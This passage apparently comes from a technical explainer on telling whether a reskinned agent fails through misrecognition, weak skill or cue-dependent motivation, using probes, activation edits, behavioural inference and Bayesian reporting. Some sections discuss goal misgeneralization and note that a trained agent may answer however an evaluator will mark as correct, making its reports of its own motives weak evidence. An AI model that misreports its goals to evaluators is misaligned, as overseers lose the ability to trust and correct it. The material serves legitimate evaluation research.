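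A Harbor agent could show the opposite pattern, with a value estimate that rises near the buoy while the policy steers toward the lamp. Part of the network would then have learned that the buoy brings reward, so a complete failure to recognize the outcome would be unlikely. Evaluators should therefore test the two outputs separately. A language model usually has no value output, but evaluators can train a probe to predict its final score.

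### Information that doesn't guide action

An agent can represent something without pursuing it. A tugboat heading for the lamp may still track the buoy, if only to steer around it, and a probe could then read the buoy's position perfectly.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found something similar with GPT-OSS-20B in a maze with a key and a door. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way anyway. They also tracked which move the model preferred at each point in its reasoning. It switched from an optimal move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases it answered all six questions about its current surroundings correctly both before and after the switch.

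To measure such failures, they estimated the model's beliefs with probes and used its choices to infer how much it valued each state. Their belief–action gap is the average value of the best move minus that of the move the model made, both calculated from those beliefs. Suppose the tugboat believes there is an 80% chance that the buoy is to the east and a 20% chance that it is to the west, and that a move toward the buoy is worth 10 and a move away is worth 0. Going east is worth 8 on average and going west is worth 2, so a boat that goes west has a gap of 6. A boat that goes east has no gap, even if the buoy is in the west, because only its belief was wrong.

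The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. This may overstate the improvement, because the decoded beliefs also became vaguer, which tends to make different moves look closer in value. The inferred values also predicted behavior poorly. In held-out states, the values predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing.

Measuring the gap also can't reveal a consistent preference for the wrong thing. If the tugboat always goes to the lamp, the method will infer that it values the lamp and find no gap. The inferred values would be more informative in that case.

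### Editing what the agent represents

The surest way to find out whether an agent uses a representation is to change it and see what the agent does. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) is an early example. It studies a network that heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the top-right corner in others. One of the network's middle layers has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese.

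They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from other mazes and checked the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. This move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. In a simpler experiment, they raised one of the layer's 32,768 activations, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze.

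The edits only partly controlled where the agent went. With the single edit, the average probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647, and editing all 11 channels raised it only to 0.695. Moving the actual cheese raised it further, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The agent also ignored some edited locations, just as it ignores some real cheese. The channels may therefore represent where the cheese is, while something else determines whether the agent goes there.

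An edit that reduces pursuit is harder to interpret. The researchers measured how the activations differed with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted that difference while the agent was playing. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, but it may not have lost motivation, because the subtraction often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese.

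Bush and colleagues had more success with plans. They built Sokoban levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Making these edits in the network's last layer caused the agent to solve the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of the same size. Similar edits to the plan for a box worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random ones. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the plans that the probes detect.

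The same approach has worked less well in language models. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that required different moves and copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer, did change it. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so that result reveals little about how the model represents the goal.

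Okcu and colleagues tried to steer the model toward a particular move by editing activations from late in its reasoning. They chose these activations because a probe could predict from them how settled the model's choice was. The edits produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no more often than random edits did. Inserting into the model's reasoning a sentence that endorsed its second choice changed the preferred move in every case where the model's confidence was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

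The failed edits don't prove that the model doesn't use the information. It may store the same fact in many layers, so that changing one layer leaves enough copies elsewhere to keep the behavior the same. The probe may also have found a by-product of the decision instead of its cause.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that probes can find goals. They argue that the same goal can take very different forms in different systems, and that it may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse that looks for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers couldn't identify the task from a network's weights.

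That experiment compared the weights of separately trained networks, which is a different problem from reading one network's activations while it plays. The mouse example is more relevant to a reskin. An Orchard agent that always pursued gold things may never have represented the apple as the outcome, so a probe trained to find "the outcome" in Orchard might detect gold instead. The probe's failure in Harbor wouldn't mean that the agent had lost anything.

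An evaluator can edit the represented positions of several objects instead of assuming in advance which one is the goal. If moving the represented lamp redirects the tugboat but moving the represented buoy does not, the lamp is the likelier goal. If the buoy edits start to redirect the boat once the buoy is painted gold, the paint has probably triggered pursuit of the buoy. Because the paint might change how the agent encodes position, the evaluator should train a separate position probe for each color and confirm that every edit changes the probe's reading. Making random edits of the same size and checking that the boat still avoids whirlpools would help rule out the possibility that the edits disrupt the agent's behavior generally.

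## Combining the tests into a diagnosis

An evaluator should run the reskin first, then the tests of recognition, skill, motive and internals, in that order, because each test relies on something the earlier ones check. If the Harbor agent mistakes the flag for a hazard, its failure to fetch the flag will look like a lack of skill. If it can't steer around whirlpools, painting the buoy gold won't improve its score, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that gold doesn't affect its motivation.

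| Test | What it takes for granted | Result that can end the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Reskin | The original task and the test software still work | The two skins have different rules, or the agent now fails Orchard too |
| Recognition | The reskin is fair | The agent fails the checks, and a mapping key without motive cues restores its Orchard score |
| Skill | The agent understands what each subtask requires | The agent does badly on the subtasks despite normal effort, and its measured skills predict its score in the full game |
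| Motive | The agent recognizes the outcome and can reach it | A cue that carries no information restores pursuit of the outcome |
| Internals | The evaluator knows which facts to look for | Usually none, though editing what the agent represents can support or overturn an earlier result |

If the reskin is faulty, the evaluator can't make a diagnosis and has to repair the reskin and start again. If the agent fails a comprehension check, the inquiry continues, because the agent may have a second problem. If it still loses after receiving the mapping key and passing the check, the evaluator should leave the key in place and go on to the skill test.

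The evaluator sometimes has to change the order of the tests. If the agent puts less effort into the subtasks in Harbor than in Orchard, the evaluator should test the motive cue before drawing conclusions about skill.

The evaluator should report "undetermined" if nobody decided beforehand which new object counts as the outcome, if the agent fails the same comprehension checks in Orchard, or if the favored explanation changes under slightly different but equally reasonable assumptions. The report should still list the explanations that remain. If the evaluator has ruled out only a lack of skill, the developer still knows not to spend money on steering practice.

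### Agents and devices

Some evaluators have only a recording of the agent's moves and can't ask it questions or change the game. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed a way to estimate from such a recording whether a system is pursuing a goal. They compare two kinds of description. A device description is a table of responses, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually makes one of the best moves toward it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

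P(agent | moves) = *p*ₐ / (*p*ₐ + *p*_d),

where *p*ₐ is the probability of the moves averaged over all the possible goals, and *p*_d is their probability averaged over all the possible devices.

Suppose the tugboat follows a winding channel for eight moves and reaches the lamp at its end. At each step, only one move shortens the route. If the lamp is the goal, the probability of eight best moves in a row, averaged over every error rate from 0 to 1, is 1/9. With 100 equally likely goal squares, *p*ₐ is about 1/900, since the other squares add very little to it.

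Suppose the boat faces each of four situations twice and always responds to the same situation in the same way. Under the device description, the first response to a situation has a probability of 1/4, because there are four possible moves. Its repetition has a probability of 2/5, because one example has made that response more likely. That gives 1/10 for each situation and 1/10,000 for all four. The probability that the boat is an agent is then (1/900) / (1/900 + 1/10,000), or about 92%.

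Orseau and his colleagues got sensible results when they tried the method in a small grid world with colored balloons. A system running in circles was almost certainly a device by their measure, and one that went straight to a balloon was almost certainly an agent. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away also counted as an agent, because its route was hard to explain otherwise. A system that moved at random for 100 steps had an 8% probability of being an agent, because the device description predicted its moves slightly better, though neither description predicted them well.

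Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison and tested it on four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid:

| Type of path | How the system moves | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Takes the shortest route to the usual goal | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Takes the shortest route to the old goal after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
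| Capability failure | Moves at random unless it meets the one route it has memorized | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | Takes the shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The comparison clearly separates goal misgeneralization from capability failure. But the paths come from hand-written rules rather than from trained agents, so the cases are unusually clean. An agent with a half-learned skill would be harder to classify.

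The probabilities also depend on which goals and devices the evaluator allows. In this grid, a device could respond only to its last move and the type of square ahead. If the class of devices were general enough to include programs that plan routes to goals, the device description would predict purposeful behavior much better. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful set of goals is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

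### Two classes, three causes

Even a perfect version of this comparison couldn't distinguish between the three explanations for a failed reskin. A tugboat that mistakes the lamp for the buoy (a recognition failure) and one that prefers the lamp (a different goal) may make the same eight moves and both score 92%.

The same problem arises when the agent has a mistaken map. Suppose the boat wants the buoy but believes the buoy is in the northeast corner, and goes straight there. If every square counts as a possible goal, the comparison will identify a competent agent whose goal is the northeast corner. Orseau and colleagues' framework can describe this boat correctly because it allows the agent's model of its environment to be imperfect, but the evaluator would need to know what the boat believes. This is why Arghal and colleagues judged moves against both the true grid and a map decoded from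 the model's activations.

Each cause can produce behavior of either kind:

| Cause | Behavior that looks like an agent's | Behavior that looks like a device's |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition failure | Goes straight to the lamp, mistaking it for the buoy | Wanders because nothing looks familiar |
| Competence failure | Reaches the buoy by a long route and runs out of moves | Repeats a memorized sequence that no longer works |
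| Motivational cue-dependence | Goes straight to the lamp because it is gold | Drifts because nothing prompts it to act |

The comparison still helps describe the failure. If a tugboat is probably an agent, the evaluator can look for the goal that best predicts its moves, then test whether it knows what the goal object is.

### A worked example

Combining several tests gives a better diagnosis, and an evaluator can use Bayes' rule to decide how much each result should count. Suppose the Harbor agent passes a comprehension check and does well on all the component skills, but doesn't try to recover after a setback. Based on experience with similar agents, the evaluator starts with prior probabilities of 0.5 for a recognition failure, 0.3 for a competence failure and 0.2 for cue-dependent motivation.

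For each cause, the evaluator estimates how likely an agent with that problem would be to produce each result. Multiplying down each column and dividing by the total of the three products gives the final probabilities:

| | Recognition | Competence | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Passes the comprehension check | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Component skills intact | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
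| No recovery attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.0210 | 0.0162 | 0.1296 |
| Final probability | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

Motivation started as the least likely cause and is now the most likely, but this conclusion depends heavily on how good the comprehension check is. If agents with recognition failures could pass it 60% of the time instead of 20%, perhaps by copying from the legend, the final probabilities would be 0.30 for recognition, 0.08 for competence and 0.62 for motivation.

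The evaluator can estimate these numbers by testing copies of the agent with known faults. One group might receive a false legend, another might have some of its steering moves replaced at random, and a third might be trained with rewards only for the lamp. If four of 20 copies with the false legend pass the check, the estimated rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. As the rate rises across that range, the final probability of a motivational problem falls from 0.85 to 0.68. The deliberate faults may also differ from natural ones.

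The starting probabilities also affect the diagnosis. An evaluator who began with 0.60 for recognition, 0.35 for competence and 0.05 for motivation would end with 0.42 for motivation from the same results. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing a threshold before testing, such as 0.75, and naming a cause only if its probability stays above the threshold for every reasonable set of numbers. By that standard, this case is undetermined, although motivation is the best guess.

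### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the numbers in a column assumes that the tests are independent given the cause, meaning that once we know why the agent is failing, one test's result doesn't help us predict another's. Related tests often violate this assumption.

Suppose the evaluator also notices that the agent used few moves. A boat that stops after a setback will use few moves whatever made it stop. If its stopping fully explains the low number of moves, the probability of a motivational problem should stay at 0.78. Treating the low number of moves as new evidence, with the same likelihoods as the missing recovery attempt (0.3, 0.3 and 0.8), would wrongly raise that probability to 0.90.

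An agent can make the same error on several comprehension questions that it can answer from one legend, or on several subtasks that share a confusing instruction. The evaluator can treat such a group as one test, or measure how often copies with each known fault produce the whole combination of results and use that single frequency in the calculation.

The calculation also assumes that the agent has exactly one of the three faults. If a combination is plausible, it needs its own column, with likelihoods from copies of the agent that have both faults.

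### What behavior can't establish

The likelihoods in the example rest on assumptions about how agents with each problem behave, and observing behavior can only partly justify those assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner includes the agent's biases, false beliefs and limitations, so failures of recognition and skill both belong to the planner, while motivation belongs to the reward function.

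They prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof is short, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is. For a tugboat that goes straight to the lamp, at least three descriptions fit:

- It wants the lamp and makes the best moves toward it.
- It wants to avoid the lamp and always makes the worst possible moves for doing so.
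- It wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

Watching the boat in more situations doesn't help, because the three descriptions can be extended to predict the same move everywhere. Choosing the simplest description doesn't help either, because a short computer program can turn any behavior into a description of a fixed routine with no goal, and reversing both the reward function and the planner barely lengthens a description.

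Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible description of a person is more complex than these odd alternatives because it has to specify many biases. That argument may not apply to a small game agent, since "takes the shortest route to the lamp" is already very simple. But the reversed version of that description is about as simple, so the ambiguity remains.

The agent's beliefs are just as hard to determine. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that an agent's goal and its model of the world cannot both be inferred from its behavior without further assumptions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls short of a required standard of performance on some set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world under which the same behavior would have met the standard. A failing Harbor agent could therefore look competent if the evaluator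 were free to attribute any beliefs to it.

### What well-chosen tests can identify

Stronger assumptions make more positive results possible. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's rewards. Representational ambiguity comes from the choice of units and is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to all of them never changes what the agent should do. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions that differ in more than units lead to the same behavior in the environments tested so far. For example, if the golden apple is the only gold object in Orchard, the agent's behavior there can't distinguish a preference for apples from a preference for gold.

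Well-chosen environments can remove experimental ambiguity. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first finds the most valuable state by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each round. Seven rounds would be enough for Harbor's 100 squares, and finding the least valuable state takes a similar number. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the buoy is worth 1, a whirlpool is worth 0, and the boat switches to the gamble when the chance of getting the buoy passes 70%, that state is worth 0.7.

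This requires complete control over what every action does, which few evaluators have. Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. Even the best result from a single maze had an error of more than 5 points, when the largest reward was 10. They therefore developed a procedure that picks each maze in a series to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

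Their results assume that the agent always acts optimally for its own reward function. If an agent misreads the maze or plans badly, its choices would be misleading evidence of its motives. This is another reason to test recognition and skill before motive. Once an agent has passed those tests, its choices are much better evidence of what it wants.

### Predicting Harbor from Orchard

An evaluator could skip some of the tests if studying the agent's Orchard games were enough to predict how it will behave in Harbor. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an evaluator can predict this way. They assume that the agent has a model of the world, chooses what it expects to work best and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment.

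The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has observed, but a different treatment is better for the new patients under each model. On a 0-to-1 outcome scale, the AI could expect treatment 1 to do up to 0.4 worse than treatment 0 or up to 0.8 better, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

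Predictions improve if the new situation was common in the original environment, or if the observer has seen the agent perform competently in several environments. Bellot and colleagues prove that prediction becomes impossible if the agent learns only that part of the environment has changed, and not how, because the observer then can't rule out any decision. An agent that enters Harbor without a legend is in a similar position. Its Orchard record may show great skill, but an evaluator can't tell from that record alone what the agent will take a red flag to be.

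All of this assumes that the observer can see the rewards the agent cares about. If the agent has a different goal and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the measured reward, the range of possible preferences in the medical example widens to −1 through 1. If the agent's private measure of health agrees with the official one at least 90% of the time when the official one is good, the range is about −0.64 to 0.82. So even a rough assumption about the agent's goal can narrow the range.

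Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show why a perfect record in training can't justify that assumption. They call a training environment ambiguous if two goals have the same set of best policies under all the training conditions. If the two goals have different best policies in new conditions, and the training method could produce any agent that is fully capable in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in those new conditions. The result shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. Real training methods favor some features over others, as they did when one maze agent followed color instead of shape.

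An agent rewarded for correct answers may learn to be honest, or it may learn to give whatever answer the evaluator would mark as correct. The difference hardly matters for a question such as "What does the flag do?", because the evaluator knows the answer and the agent must know it too to get it right. But the evaluator can't check the answer to a question such as "Did you want to reach the buoy?", so the agent's account of its own motives is much weaker evidence than its answers about the game.

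### Is there a fact to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more fundamental objection, that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score reflects how well a chosen formal model fits a system. Someone using a different model could reach a different but equally useful conclusion.

One argument concerns how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. These goals predict the same behavior until somebody moves the cheese or offers the mouse bread, and there are always further distinctions to draw. In a maze with no cheese, no route is better than any other, so wandering at random fits the goal of finding cheese as well as anything else does. With a second mouse, the best move for each may depend on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

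These are good reasons to be cautious about a claim such as "the agent wants the buoy", but they matter less when comparing two skins. An evaluator can define the outcome as touching the buoy, count how often the boat heads for it with and without gold paint, and report the difference. The result doesn't depend on whether the boat's deepest goal is the buoy, the points or the end of the episode, though an evaluator who defined the outcome differently could reasonably get a different result. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures in suitable settings. Orseau and colleagues also describe their probability as subjective.

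### What interventions add

Besides observing the agent, evaluators can supply a mapping key, paint the buoy, change a prompt, retrain a copy or edit its activations. People often use such interventions to distinguish incompetence from unwillingness, and the results are usually informative.

This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, however. Their observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, which could include every possible prompt and color of paint. Such changes help because the evaluator also makes assumptions about what each one does:

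- The mapping key changes only what the agent knows, and the paint changes only what it pursues.
- The subtasks use the same skills as the full game, and the agent tries hard at them.
- Brief retraining reveals a skill that the agent already had.
- The agent tends to move toward what it wants, which rules out the tugboat that hates the lamp but always makes the worst moves for avoiding it.

Control tests can partly check the first three assumptions, but behavior alone can't confirm the fourth. People rely on the fourth whenever they judge one another's motives, and they often reach the same judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

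The difference between the two descriptions of the reversed tugboat matters in practice because they predict different results if a developer improves the planner. With a better planner, a boat that wants to reach the lamp would get there faster, but one that wants to avoid the lamp would move away from it. Probing can provide some evidence about which planner the agent has, since two networks with identical behavior may work differently inside. But the evaluator has to assume that the decoded information plays the role it appears to play.

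### Mixed causes

An agent may have several problems at once, and how much each fix helps can depend on the order in which the evaluator makes them. Suppose an agent wins 85% of its Orchard games. In Harbor, it recognizes the buoy in half of its games and tries to reach it in 60% of those, and its weaker steering reduces its chance of success by a fifth. If these problems are independent, it wins 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 20%, of its Harbor games.

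Supplying a mapping key first raises the agent's success rate from 20% to 41%. Supplying it after fixing the other two problems raises the rate from 43% to 85%. Neither gain in percentage points is the true share of the failure due to recognition. It is clearer to report that the recognition problem roughly halves the agent's success rate, which is true in either order.

One problem may also cause another. An agent that doesn't understand the game may stop trying, as people did in the hardest version of the key-and-door game. A mapping key could then restore both recognition and effort, and the evaluator might conclude that motivation had never been a problem. Measuring effort again after supplying the mapping key would show that effort had recovered too. The developer would still need to fix only the recognition problem, because it caused the lack of effort.

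If even a difficulty curve and a count of attempts can't separate two problems, the report should name both without estimating their relative sizes.

### Causes that change

The cause of failure can also change over time. Suppose an agent plays 40 Harbor games. In the first 20, it passes 30% of the comprehension checks and wins 15% of the games. In the last 20, it passes 90% of the checks but still wins only 25% of the games. By then, the agent has learned what the objects are, and something else accounts for most of its losses. The averages over all 40 games, 60% and 20%, hide this change and look like a steady, partial recognition failure. The evaluator should diagnose the early and late games separately, using only evidence from each period.

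A goal can even change within a single episode. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a system heads toward a magenta balloon but turns toward a green one before reaching it. An agent description with a single fixed goal predicts this path badly, so the comparison favors a device. The researchers then allowed the goal to change, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, so that later changes were less likely. The agent description became by far the better one. These are the negative logarithms of the path's probability, with lower numbers indicating a better prediction:

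| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent whose goal can change | 30.3 |
| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent with one fixed goal | 92.1 |

A Harbor agent that sets off for the buoy and then turns toward the lamp could also look incompetent to an evaluator who assumes it has one goal throughout. If it turns whenever the lamp comes into view, the lamp may be a motive cue. But an evaluator who allows too many changes of goal would make the opposite error, because a random path can look purposeful if the supposed goal changes at every step.

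### A reporting template

A short report should give enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the tests or challenge the conclusion. This one uses the agent from the Bayesian example:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome, chosen before testing | Touching the grey buoy |
| Scores | Orchard 85%, Harbor 20%, with 100 matched games in each |
| Reskin | A search program needed the same number of moves in every matched pair |
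| Recognition | The agent passed the comprehension check, but so did 4 of 20 copies with a false legend |
| Skill | The agent did as well on the subtasks as in Orchard, with similar effort |
| Recovery | The agent made no new attempt after a setback |
| Motive | No test of the suspected cue yet |
| Internals | No access |
| Final probabilities | Motivation 0.78, recognition 0.13, competence 0.10; motivation ranges from 0.68 to 0.85 with the estimated reliability of the comprehension check |
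| Main assumptions | One cause at a time, independent tests, and starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Diagnosis | Undetermined, with cue-dependent motivation the most likely cause |
| Next test | Run Harbor with the mapping key, gold paint, both and neither |
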